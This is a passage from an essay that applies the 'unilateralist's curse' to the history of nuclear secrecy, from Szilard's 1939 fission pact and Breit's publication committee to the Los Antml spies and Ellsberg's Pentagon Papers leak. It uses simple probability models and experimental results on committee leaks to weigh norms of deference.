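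Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish as well. By Szilard's account, he did so partly because Rabi had mistaken private sharing, which the scheme depended on, for a leak. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and took this as evidence that they had already spread. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The French work may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

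### Why the Paris group published

Weart sets out several reasons the French later recalled for publishing. Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. His team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and that they might struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, promoted as far as they knew by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They also expected manuscripts circulated privately to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

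The French were no more mistaken about the bomb than most of their colleagues. Physicists then imagined a weapon made from tons of natural uranium, and the French were right that nobody would build one soon. They had not considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form later used in the Hiroshima bomb. Bohr and Fermi made much the same estimate and also doubted that the secret could be kept, but both had been willing to cooperate. So misjudging the danger can't by itself explain the French refusal.

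A better explanation is that the French doubted the other laboratories. A group that stays silent while a rival publishes loses the credit without protecting the secret. Suppose a laboratory has nine partners and expects each to keep the pact with probability 90%, independently of the others. The chance s that all nine do so is 0.9^9, or 39%. Let G be the good that the laboratory thinks a complete silence would do, and L its own loss if it stays silent and somebody else publishes. Silence is the better choice only if

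sG > (1 − s)L.

With s at 39%, G must be at least 1.6 times L. If each partner were 99% reliable, s would be 91%, and G would need to be only about a tenth of L. The numbers are invented, but a modest rise in trust makes a large difference when a pact needs everybody. Weart suggests the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

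Doubt about whether others would comply doesn't fully explain Joliot-Curie's decision to publish. Before his last cable, Szilard had told him that the Americans were holding back their papers and that the Carnegie group would cooperate. If compliance had been his only concern, he should at least have waited to see whether this was true. It seems likely that his dislike of secrecy and his hopes for nuclear power also influenced him, and that the press report gave him a convenient reason to act on them.

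The physicist Henry Smyth gives a simpler reason in the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He says Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. This is probably the same grievance about the Carnegie work, and it fits the first French cable, but it doesn't explain why Szilard's correction failed to change Joliot-Curie's mind.

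It is also unclear whether publication did more harm than good. Weart writes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously", which seems too strong. The German programme never came close to a bomb, while British research later helped persuade American officials to expand their own. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, reports that the idea of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. But nobody could have known then that the German effort would fail, so Szilard's request was reasonable even if the disclosure value turned out to be positive.

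### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued to publish. Szilard began to withhold his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In his covering letter to the *Physical Review*, Szilard (1940) asked the editor not to print it until somebody had consulted Washington. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. He recalled that Einstein warned officials the paper would be published in due course if they took no interest, and that a government committee then met and asked Szilard to hold it back.

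The most valuable result that spring was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding this, but he kept it secret when Pegram asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also misled the British, who came to regard carbon as unpromising.

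In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication by falsely implying that an official secrecy programme existed. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson describing the first step towards that element. They had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

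By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up the system that Szilard lacked. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. The council set up a Reference Committee to control publication in every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit said he had given the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

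If an editor doubted whether to publish a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to all the members, who included Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner. They commented by mail on whether it should appear, and Breit told the editor the outcome. Neither Smyth nor Weart mentions a formal vote or a veto. The members let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.

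Authors gave up immediate publication but kept their claim to the discovery. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, each with its date and an acknowledgement of its author's public spirit. This mattered most to young physicists, for whom Szilard had proposed extra pay in return for silence. APS News (2024) recounts that the papers appeared in 1946. John Tate, the journal's editor, warned the president of the American Physical Society that publishing material once regarded as classified might bring criticism.

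The 1939 pact had depended on the restraint of every laboratory, but the new system worked through a small number of editors. An author who submitted a sensitive paper did not have to agree with the committee about it, as long as he did not send it elsewhere. Breit also had the authority of a national institution, whereas Szilard had no job or official standing.

The war mattered at least as much as the committee's design. NIST's *World War II Research* dates effective control of American journals to after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. French and British physicists had already stopped publishing, so an American who withheld a paper was less likely to lose credit to somebody abroad. Smyth praises the scientists' complete cooperation, but adds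 that war work soon absorbed most physicists and almost no papers reached the committee. The committee therefore faced its hardest test for only a short time.

The committee could hide what physicists had found, but outsiders could still see that publication had stopped. TIME reported that "voluntary censorship" covered all American scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

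Biologists later made a voluntary agreement that held in peacetime. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg objected, but the organisers did not need unanimity. Szilard's pact had asked physicists to withhold finished results, so a physicist could gain credit and end the secret simply by publishing. The biologists' agreement was easier to keep because it restricted the experiments themselves. A biologist who broke it would gain credit only by publishing, which would reveal the breach to colleagues and funders.

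### Compartmentalisation

When the US government took over the atomic work, it replaced voluntary silence with restricted access. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, relied on compartmentalisation, by which he wanted people to know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could spend their shifts adjusting dials without knowing what the plants produced.

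The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that perhaps a thousand had known the work concerned atoms, and no more than a few dozen had known its full meaning. The second figure is probably too low if it includes everyone who could explain how the bomb worked, because many junior scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, knew a great deal.

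Grimes's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At his lowest rate, about four exposures per million people per year, 130,000 informed people would have a 41% chance of exposing a secret in a given year. For a thousand people, the chance is 0.4%. But the formula applies only to people who know something worth telling. Those who knew the design were concentrated at Los Alamos, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, resisted strict compartmentalization.

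In April 1943 Robert Serber gave the first arrivals a series of lectures that began by stating plainly that the aim was a bomb. Oppenheimer then held a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff. Groves considered it a serious security risk but tolerated it. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks, largely because he thought that Groves's security rules would cripple the research. (Condon was the society president to whom Tate wrote in 1946.)

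There was a good argument for open discussion, because nobody knew in advance which physicist would need which fact, and one group often needed another's measurements to solve a design problem. Secrecy between sites could also be dangerous. When Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, he found staff handling uranium solutions without knowing that uranium in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium. Richard Feynman went there to explain the danger, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

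Groves's argument was also sound, because anyone at the colloquium could pass on what others said, and the laboratory could not identify in advance who might want to. Breit had organised the physicists' silence and led the early work on bomb design. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had already resigned in frustration at slow progress and security breaches. Oppenheimer, who wanted the physicists to talk freely to each other, eventually took over his job.

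### Hall and Rotblat

Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard at 18 and worked on implosion, a method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. He offered information to Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in October 1944. He later passed on details of the design and took no payment. He said long afterwards that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, particularly if the country fell into a depression after the war.

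Hall was a dissenting insider who passed information to a single foreign government. He consulted one friend, who had no access to the laboratory and shared his politics, so nobody with both knowledge and a different view had a chance to correct him. In a statement published in 1997, he admitted that he had been immature and too sure of himself, and that he had misjudged the Soviet state. He also suggested that the end of the American nuclear monopoly might have prevented a later American nuclear attack, perhaps on China, and said he was not ashamed of what he had done.

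Bohr also feared a nuclear arms race, but he tried to act through the two governments that held the secret. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed before they used the bomb. He did not propose sharing the bomb's design. In September, a month before Hall went to New York, they rejected the idea, and Bohr's effort changed nothing. Hall, who was 19, acted on his own judgment instead of respecting the governments' authority as Bohr had, and what he did could not be reversed.

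Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, also gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, independently of Hall. In the basic model, a second release adds nothing because the first has already ended the secret. Here it had value because Soviet officials feared deception and could compare the two accounts. Even if 2,000 people at Los Alamos knew something useful, two disclosers in two years is a rate of 5 per 10,000 people per year, twice the highest rate that Grimes found. However, Fuchs had begun spying in Britain, so he was not an ordinary recruit who changed his mind. Two-person control would not have helped, because Hall carried what he knew in his head.

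Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, disagreed with the project and left without disclosing anything. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home. His superiors agreed on condition that he not tell colleagues his real reason, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

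By resigning, Rotblat avoided helping to build a weapon he no longer thought justified, and left the decision about the secret to others. The project continued without him. Because he had to stay silent about his motives, his colleagues didn't learn that an informed physicist had doubts strong enough to resign over. Some of them had doubts of their own, and might have given them more weight if they had known about his.

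Bostrom and colleagues use an earlier episode in Rotblat's life as a possible case of the curse. In 1939 he realised that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues. They write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. This overstates his role, because by Weart's account Thomson had decided to warn the British government after the French paper in April, several months before Rotblat spoke. When many people can reach the same conclusion independently, it is hard to tell which disclosure made the difference.

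### One holdout or one veto

Szilard's 1939 scheme needed every physicist's consent to keep the secret, so one laboratory could end it. Breit's committee instead required agreement to publish. If releasing a secret requires everyone's consent, any member can block it, which is the reverse form of the curse. Most committees can choose a rule between these two extremes.

This example models a vote by six reviewers, the number on Breit's uranium subcommittee. As in the basic model, each reviewer independently judges whether a release has V* = −1 or V* = +1, and is right 84.1% of the time. The table gives the group's errors for each possible number of required approvals.

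| Approvals needed | Chance of allowing a harmful release | Chance of blocking a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 64.5% | nearly 0% |
| 2 of 6 | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 6 | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.1% | 24.4% |
| 6 of 6 | nearly 0% | 64.5% |

Requiring three or four approvals keeps both harmful releases and mistaken refusals fairly rare. A committee more worried about harmful releases can require four, but requiring six adds very little safety and blocks most of the releases that ought to happen. Requiring several approvals helps less if the reviewers share the same blind spots, as physicists on the same project may well do.

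Voting also requires that the people who know the secret can find each other and discuss it. Breit could write to the main American researchers, but Hall could not have called a vote at Los Alamos without exposing himself as a possible spy. Voting also depends on the losing side accepting the result, even though each member can still leak the secret.

Fehrler and Hahn (2020), in *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, studied how the possibility of a leak affects a committee. In their laboratory game, three experts advise two decision-makers on a project, which goes ahead only if both decision-makers agree. The project has a 20% chance of harming everyone. Otherwise it benefits society as a whole, but one side gains and the other loses. Each decision-maker represents one side and has an expert who shares his interests. The third expert gains from any project that is good overall.

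Each expert has an even chance of learning which kind of project it is. Experts who know can show the others proof or keep quiet, but they can't lie. They then vote by majority on a recommendation. Fehrler and Hahn ran three versions with 90 participants each. In the secret version, the decision-makers saw only the recommendation. In the transparent version, they also saw the experts' evidence and votes. In the third, the meeting was secret, but an expert could leak the facts afterwards. The leaker then lost 2 points and each of the other experts lost 1.

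A decision-maker who learns that his side will lose from a project has good reason to veto it, so an expert on that side can stop it by leaking that information. Experts who want the project should foresee this and hide their evidence, even from the committee. Fehrler and Hahn predicted that the mere possibility of leaks would lead to the same decisions as full transparency, and that good projects would fail even if nobody leaked.

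| Result | Secrecy | Secrecy with possible leaks | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who shared evidence of a good project | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| Good projects adopted after experts shared such evidence | 53% | 19% | 6% |
| All projects adopted, when winners gained 15 and losers lost 5 | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| All projects adopted, when winners gained 12 and losers lost 10 | 38% | 22% | 9% |

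The possibility of leaks made people share less and adopt fewer projects, as predicted. It was slightly less damaging than transparency, which contradicts one prediction. When winners stood to gain much more than losers stood to lose, the groups did significantly better under secrecy. When gains and losses were nearly equal, the differences in welfare were too small to be reliable. In a later summary on the Journal of Politics blog, *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions*, the two economists report that the journal replicated the analysis.

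Somebody leaked in almost half of all rounds, although in theory nobody should have, because experts would have withheld anything worth leaking. Many experts naively shared evidence for projects they wanted, even though keeping quiet would have raised the chance of adoption by 7 to 10 percentage points.

These leakers were defending their own side's interests, so they differ from the altruists in the model of the curse. The effect on discussion could be similar in a committee that reviews secrets, because a member who expects a colleague to go public has reason to withhold the most sensitive evidence. The others then vote without it. Breit's reviewers probably had less of this problem, since they saw whole papers and most wanted the same side to win the war.

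Participants did not always leak when doing so would have earned them more money. When the committee recommended a good project that would hurt an informed expert's side, the facts leaked only about 60% of the time. Fehrler and Hahn suggest that some experts were reluctant to wreck a project that benefited the group, though the small cost of leaking may also have deterred them.

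## Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers: should he have deferred?

The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of American policy in Vietnam from 1945 to 1967. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the analysts who wrote it, gave most of it to the press in 1971. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use his leak to test their proposal that people in a unilateralist situation should defer to others. The case is awkward for them because the proposal seems to imply that Ellsberg should have kept quiet, and many people now think he was right to leak the history.

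### Who could read the study

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, commissioned the history known as the Pentagon Papers in June 1967. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts worked on it. Half were serving military officers, a quarter civilian officials and a quarter scholars. They produced 47 volumes totaling 7,000 pages, and the Pentagon made only about 15 copies. Morton Halperin, who supervised the project, and Leslie Gelb, who ran it from day to day, marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive". "Sensitive" was not an official classification, but they added it to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment.

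Two of the copies went to the RAND Corporation, a research centre that worked for the Defense Department and employed Ellsberg. Nobody there could read them without permission from two of three people: Halperin, Gelb and Paul Warnke, another Pentagon official. Halperin explained the arrangement at Ellsberg's trial, in testimony reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*. RAND kept the volumes outside its normal system for tracking top-secret documents, because military officials could see its inventories and might have learned that the study existed. This removed some of the usual controls on the people handling the study.

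Early in 1969 Harry Rowen, RAND's president, asked the three to let Ellsberg use the study for a government project on the lessons of Vietnam. They refused. Rowen asked again, pointing out that RAND was storing the volumes as a favour, and Halperin and Gelb agreed. They didn't know that Ellsberg had already leaked at least one classified document to the *New York Times*. The rule that two of the three had to approve access was a small consensus procedure, but it covered only who could read the study, so once Ellsberg had the volumes he could release them without anyone's approval.

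### What Ellsberg tried first

Ellsberg began copying the study on the night of 1 October 1969, with help from Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague. He carried volumes out in his briefcase in the evening and returned them in the morning. The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023) describes the press as his last resort. He thought prosecutors were less likely to charge him if he gave the study to a member of Congress, and that hearings would have more impact than newspaper stories.

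In November 1969 Ellsberg gave parts of the Pentagon Papers to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright was interested at first, but a year later he told Ellsberg he would do nothing with them. Early in 1971 Senators George McGovern, Gaylord Nelson and Charles Mathias turned Ellsberg down too.

Ellsberg had meanwhile lent about 1,000 pages to researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, on condition that they not quote the pages or admit to having them. The researchers secretly passed a copy to Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter. One of the researchers, Marcus Raskin, thought Ellsberg was being too cautious and too slow. In March 1971 Ellsberg let Sheehan read the whole set, but asked him not to copy it until the newspaper had committed to publishing. Sheehan copied it while Ellsberg was on holiday.

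Several people Ellsberg trusted now had the documents, and the curse applied to them too, because the ones most eager to publish decided when it happened. If Ellsberg had changed his mind that April and deferred to his former colleagues, it would have made no difference.

Ellsberg kept four volumes on diplomatic contacts between 1964 and 1968 from the press. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, reports that he feared the Nixon administration would use their release as an excuse to halt peace talks. He had shown some of the diplomatic material to Fulbright but considered it too sensitive for a newspaper. The basic model treats disclosure as all or nothing, whereas Ellsberg chose which parts of the secret to disclose and to whom.

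He was less careful with a 1969 survey of what each government agency thought about the war. According to UMass Amherst's *Travels with Vann*, he also leaked it, and it worried the Nixon administration more than the Pentagon Papers did because it exposed the administration's own policies.

### Publication and its effects

The *Times* began publishing on 13 June 1971. After three instalments the government obtained a court order to halt publication, so Ellsberg, by then in hiding, arranged for copies to reach the *Washington Post* and then other newspapers. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the restraint. A grand jury indicted Ellsberg the same day, and by his count he eventually faced up to 115 years in prison. The judge dismissed the case in May 1973, after learning that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

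The harm seems to have been slight. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, gave the Supreme Court a secret list of 11 items that he said would cause irreparable damage if released. The National Security Archive later checked each one. The first item was the set of diplomatic volumes, which nobody had leaked. Another was a 1961 military plan that the government then published in full in its own edition of the study. Griswold himself said in 1989 that he saw no "trace of a threat to the national security" in what the newspapers had printed. His view is useful because the Archive favours openness, and its verdict alone might be discounted.

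The benefit is harder to judge. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the leak had little or no effect on the rest of the war, and that people already knew or suspected most of what it revealed, but the public did gain proof. For example, the Kennedy administration had claimed to be shocked by the 1963 coup against South Vietnam's president, but the documents showed that American officials had encouraged it. The value of the disclosure was probably positive, though perhaps smaller than Ellsberg's later fame suggests.

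### Complying in action

Under the principle of conformity, people in a unilateralist situation who are acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block an action alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They have to judge how much is enough before they know the outcome.

Insiders might do this by discussing the matter until they agree, or by correcting their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues admit that discussion is difficult when sharing the relevant facts would be the very disclosure they are debating. Ellsberg could not have consulted most officials about the study without revealing that it existed.

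Their other approach is moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Insiders can still believe that everyone else is wrong, as long as they let the group, or somebody it recognises, decide what happens. Almost any rule about who decides will work. If only the tallest of five insiders may release a secret, the chance of a harmful release at V* = −1 falls from 58% to 15.9%, the same as for one person. Nobody would accept such a rule, and it doesn't help if the tallest person has poor judgment, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more realistic norms.

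#### Deferring to existing institutions

Under the first norm, insiders should obey existing laws and customs if universal obedience would eliminate the curse. For Ellsberg, this meant following the rules on classified documents, which left the decision to the executive branch. If everyone followed those rules, there would be no unauthorised leaks and so no curse, but officials could hide their own misconduct indefinitely. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this norm sometimes requires deference to biased people, and a government deciding whether to publish evidence of government deception is a clear example.

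Congress was a better institution to defer to, since it exists partly to check the executive. However, the political theorist Rahul Sagar has argued that it can do little about secrets by itself. *Secrets and Leaks*, a CIA review of his book, summarises his argument that Congress investigates well once a leak has occurred. Until then, the few members briefed on secret activities cannot lawfully reveal them or hold public inquiries.

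Ellsberg's approaches to senators were a reasonable attempt to follow this norm. But he needed only one senator to agree, so each new person he asked gave him another chance of finding somebody who overestimated the value of release. He should therefore have treated a series of refusals as evidence that he was wrong, unless the senators had other reasons to refuse. Fulbright feared what would happen to him if he publicised stolen classified material, so his refusal was very weak evidence about whether the public should have seen the study.

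#### Holding a vote

The second norm is to promote a majority vote among everyone able to act, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. Like Theodore Hall at Los Alamos, Ellsberg could not organise such a vote. He would have had to tell dozens of people what he was considering, and any of them could have called the FBI.

Many of these voters would also have known little about the question. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that neither McNamara nor Melvin Laird, who was secretary of defense when the story broke, had read the study. Clark Clifford, who held the post between them, said he never read it either. In *Pentagon Papers*, Ellsberg recalls telling *Newsweek* editors that week that he had read it. The case for majority voting depends on voters being right more often than not, and we have no reason to expect that of people who have not seen the evidence.

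#### Imagining a vote

The third norm requires no communication among insiders. An insider discloses only after judging that a majority of those able to disclose would vote to do so. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this norm would have kept Ellsberg silent, because most people with the necessary clearance presumably opposed a leak.

Nobody polled them, and there are hints that they disagreed more than this suggests. The day after publication began, McNamara told the columnist James Reston that the *Times* should continue. Laird later told a historian he was glad the papers were public, although the attorney general said that Laird had warned him of damage at the time. But it is easier to approve of a leak that has already happened than to vote for one, so these remarks do little to weaken the concession.

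An imagined vote can also fail because insiders may misjudge each other's views. The decision then depends on the person who most overestimates colleagues' support for release, rather than the person who most overestimates its value. Suppose that most of a group of five oppose release, and that each member independently has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that at least one wrongly believes the majority is in favour is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. That is still high, though lower than the 58% chance of release when five people follow their own opinions at V* = −1. With 36 people, the number who worked on the study, even 95% accuracy leaves an 84% chance that at least one person gets it wrong.

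Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people may overestimate how much others agree with them, and claim only that the norm would reduce the curse. That claim seems right for small groups. In a large group, an imagined vote works well only if opinion is so one-sided that nobody could misjudge it, as it probably was among Ellsberg's colleagues.

### Who should have a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg might pass the test if the imagined electorate included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the study released. They give several reasons for including outsiders. Some people who can't carry out an action may be good judges of it, and others will have to live with its effects. Counting only people with the power to act may also skew the result, because those who thought the action wrong may never have acquired that power.

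With secrets, the skew is probably in the other direction, toward keeping them. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, notes that government employees must pass a security check and often swear not to reveal what they learn. People who dislike secrecy are less likely to apply for such work or to stay in it. Edward Condon's resignation from Los Alamos is one example. A vote among the remaining staff would therefore poll people whom the organisation has selected for their willingness to keep secrets.

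If every insider in the model underrates the value of release by 1.5 on average, and the secret ought to come out (V* = +1), each insider favours release only 31% of the time. A majority of five favours it 17% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 6%, because voting cancels individual errors but reinforces a shared one. If any one of the five can release the secret alone, it comes out 84% of the time. Acting separately, they would release a harmful secret (V* = −1) only 3% of the time, so it would be better to let people in such a cautious group act alone.

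This is a strong argument for including outsiders, but it doesn't settle which ones. The study affected American voters, young men facing conscription and people in both parts of Vietnam, and these groups might well have voted differently from one another. If a discloser can choose among them after reading the secret, he can imagine a majority in favor of almost any leak, as Hall could have done by saying that Soviet citizens deserved a vote on the atomic bomb.

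The choice of whether to count outsiders also decides the result, because they will usually outnumber insiders. If 12 of 15 insiders oppose a release, adding 50 outsiders, 30 of whom support it, produces a majority of 33 to 32 in favour. If the whole country voted, the insiders' knowledge would have almost no effect on the result.

One safeguard is to fix the electorate before anyone knows what the secret contains. For a government's secrets, the obvious choice is its own citizens. A discloser could also ask whether they would accept the same electorate for a secret they wanted to keep. These checks would prevent the most blatant manipulation, but outsiders cannot judge a document they haven't seen, so the insider still has to imagine how the public would judge it. An insider who finds the documents outrageous will naturally imagine an outraged public, so the "vote" may be little more than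 the insider's own opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open the question of who should vote. They add that a group may have reason to exclude anyone who intends to act whatever the result, since that person would influence the others without making the same sacrifice. On those grounds, a group could deny a vote to an insider who has already decided to leak.

### Memory and fear

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. This is difficult to test on leaks, because there are reasons to expect bias in both directions. Ellsberg's reputation as a hero does seem to have outgrown the measurable effects of what he did. But governments have good reason to publicise the damage that leaks cause, and Delmas points out that no evidence ever supported the US government's warning that the Pentagon Papers endangered troops. Cases in which an insider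 wrongly deferred count against the principle of conformity, but nobody can remember them because the secret never came out.

Their remaining reply is more convincing. Even if lone action has done more good than harm, this may be because other pressures already suppress it. Scholars in past centuries, for example, may have deferred to authority so much that the curse helped by making them slightly bolder. The principle of conformity would then be useful only where the curse is stronger than these pressures.

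Fear of punishment is the main such pressure on people with official secrets. The table uses the earlier assumption that insiders disclose only if they think the public benefit exceeds their personal loss. It also assumes five insiders and equal numbers of harmful and beneficial secrets. The last column excludes the discloser's personal loss.

| Personal loss from disclosing | Harmful secrets released (V* = −1) | Beneficial secrets released (V* = +1) | Average public gain per secret |
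|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 57.8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10.9% | 0.05 |

A moderate penalty doubles the average gain because it deters most mistaken disclosures and very few good ones. In this example, it serves the same purpose as the principle of conformity. Heavier penalties mostly deter disclosures that should happen, and asking insiders to defer as well would make the result even worse.

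Ellsberg risked spending the rest of his life in prison, and four senators who opposed the war would not do what he asked. He was probably in one of the lower rows of the table. This reply therefore preserves the theory of the curse, but it implies that the principle may not apply to cases like his.

### Is lone action mostly good?

David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back almost everywhere, so a general principle of deference would be one more obstacle to progress. His examples besides Ellsberg include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. He says anyone who thinks an action is dangerous should argue about its specific harms instead of appealing to a vague rule.

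These examples are less relevant than they look. The curse applies to well-meaning people whose estimates of a shared good differ. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who wanted something else entirely, so the curse gave them no reason to defer. Hornbein also allows for caution about weapons technology, but he thinks altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there, since everybody understands the danger. Hall is a counterexample, because he knew very well how dangerous the atomic bomb was.

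Some of the senior officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers were clearly involved in the conduct the papers revealed. A commenter on Hornbein's post argues that this was true of most people who stayed silent, and so doubts that Ellsberg's colleagues were judging the common good. That claim is too broad, because many of the analysts were officers and scholars who had only written chapters of a history, and Nixon's first reaction was to leave the matter alone because it mostly embarrassed his predecessors. An insider has good reason to give less weight to the silence of colleagues whom disclosure would hurt personally, but no comparable reason to ignore the rest.

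Armstrong offers a better way to decide when deference matters. He thinks that, apart from extreme risks, people should worry about the curse mainly where regulation is weak or technology is new. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol in the 1920s. Governments were not equipped to catch a harmful pollutant, so its designer should have taken much more care. New technologies often have no rules, and a large company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo the harm.

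By these standards the Pentagon Papers were a mild case. They described decisions at least three years old, in a field with strict rules and severe penalties, and they did not explain any new weapon. Ellsberg withheld the diplomatic volumes, which came closest to posing an extreme risk because releasing them might have prolonged a war.

The comparison with regulation has limits. The designer of a dangerous product should be more cautious when a regulator fails to control it, but an insider has more reason to act when the people who oversee secrecy use it to hide their own misconduct.

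### Conditions for a justified leak

Philosophers who write about whistleblowing usually ask what would justify a disclosure, not whether the insider should defer to a group. Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Leaks* that citizens must be able to tell just secrets from unjust ones before they can judge a leak. Sagar, as Shafer explains in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), would keep leaks of classified material illegal because no single official can be sure which disclosures will serve the public. Sagar's argument is close to the reasoning behind the curse, but it would apply equally if only one person knew the secret.

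Sagar nevertheless thinks that some illegal leaks are morally justified. Aftergood's (2014) review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* lists his five conditions. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made openly. Sagar relaxes the last condition for gross wrongdoing, because requiring leakers to identify themselves would deter even well-meaning officials. For Delmas, the secret must conceal serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate, and the insider must normally try lawful channels first and take care to minimise harm.

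Ellsberg meets most of these criteria. He had official documents showing that several administrations had misled the public, he tried going through Congress, and he withheld the most sensitive volumes. His record on openness is mixed. He went into hiding and declined to tell *Newsweek* whether he was the source, but he gave himself up about two weeks after publication began.

Most of the conditions do little to counter the curse, however, because the insider decides whether they are satisfied. If five insiders each ask whether a secret hides an abuse, or whether the threat to safety is disproportionate, the one most inclined to say yes will still decide for everyone. Delmas considers a similar objection, that officials should not decide for themselves what the public ought to know. She replies that past whistleblowers have mostly exposed secrets that few people would defend, and that the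 danger from a deluded one is "next to null" if the other two conditions hold. That is too optimistic, because a deluded insider may also be wrong about how much harm a document could do, or about whether complaining internally would be useless.

Requiring clear evidence helps more, because documents make errors less likely and let others check the claim afterwards. Openness exposes the discloser to punishment, which, like the personal loss in the table, can deter good disclosures as well as bad ones. Limiting the scope of a leak reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

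Delmas's requirement to try lawful channels does more than the other conditions to correct one person's error, provided that it brings in somebody with independent judgment. Suppose each of five insiders must persuade one such person before disclosing, and gives up if that person says no. If disclosure would be harmful (V* = −1), the insider and the person consulted would both have to make the same mistake, and the chance of a release falls from 58% to 12%. If disclosure would be beneficial (V* = +1), the secret still comes out 99.8% of the time. But if each insider may ask four people and needs only one to agree, the chance of a harmful release rises to 34%.

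Official reviewers can sometimes provide this independent judgment. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012, an American appeals panel overturned 27% of the classification decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%. These figures show that a reviewer inside the government can disagree with the agency that wants secrecy. They don't measure how often officials classify documents wrongly, because people chose which decisions to appeal.

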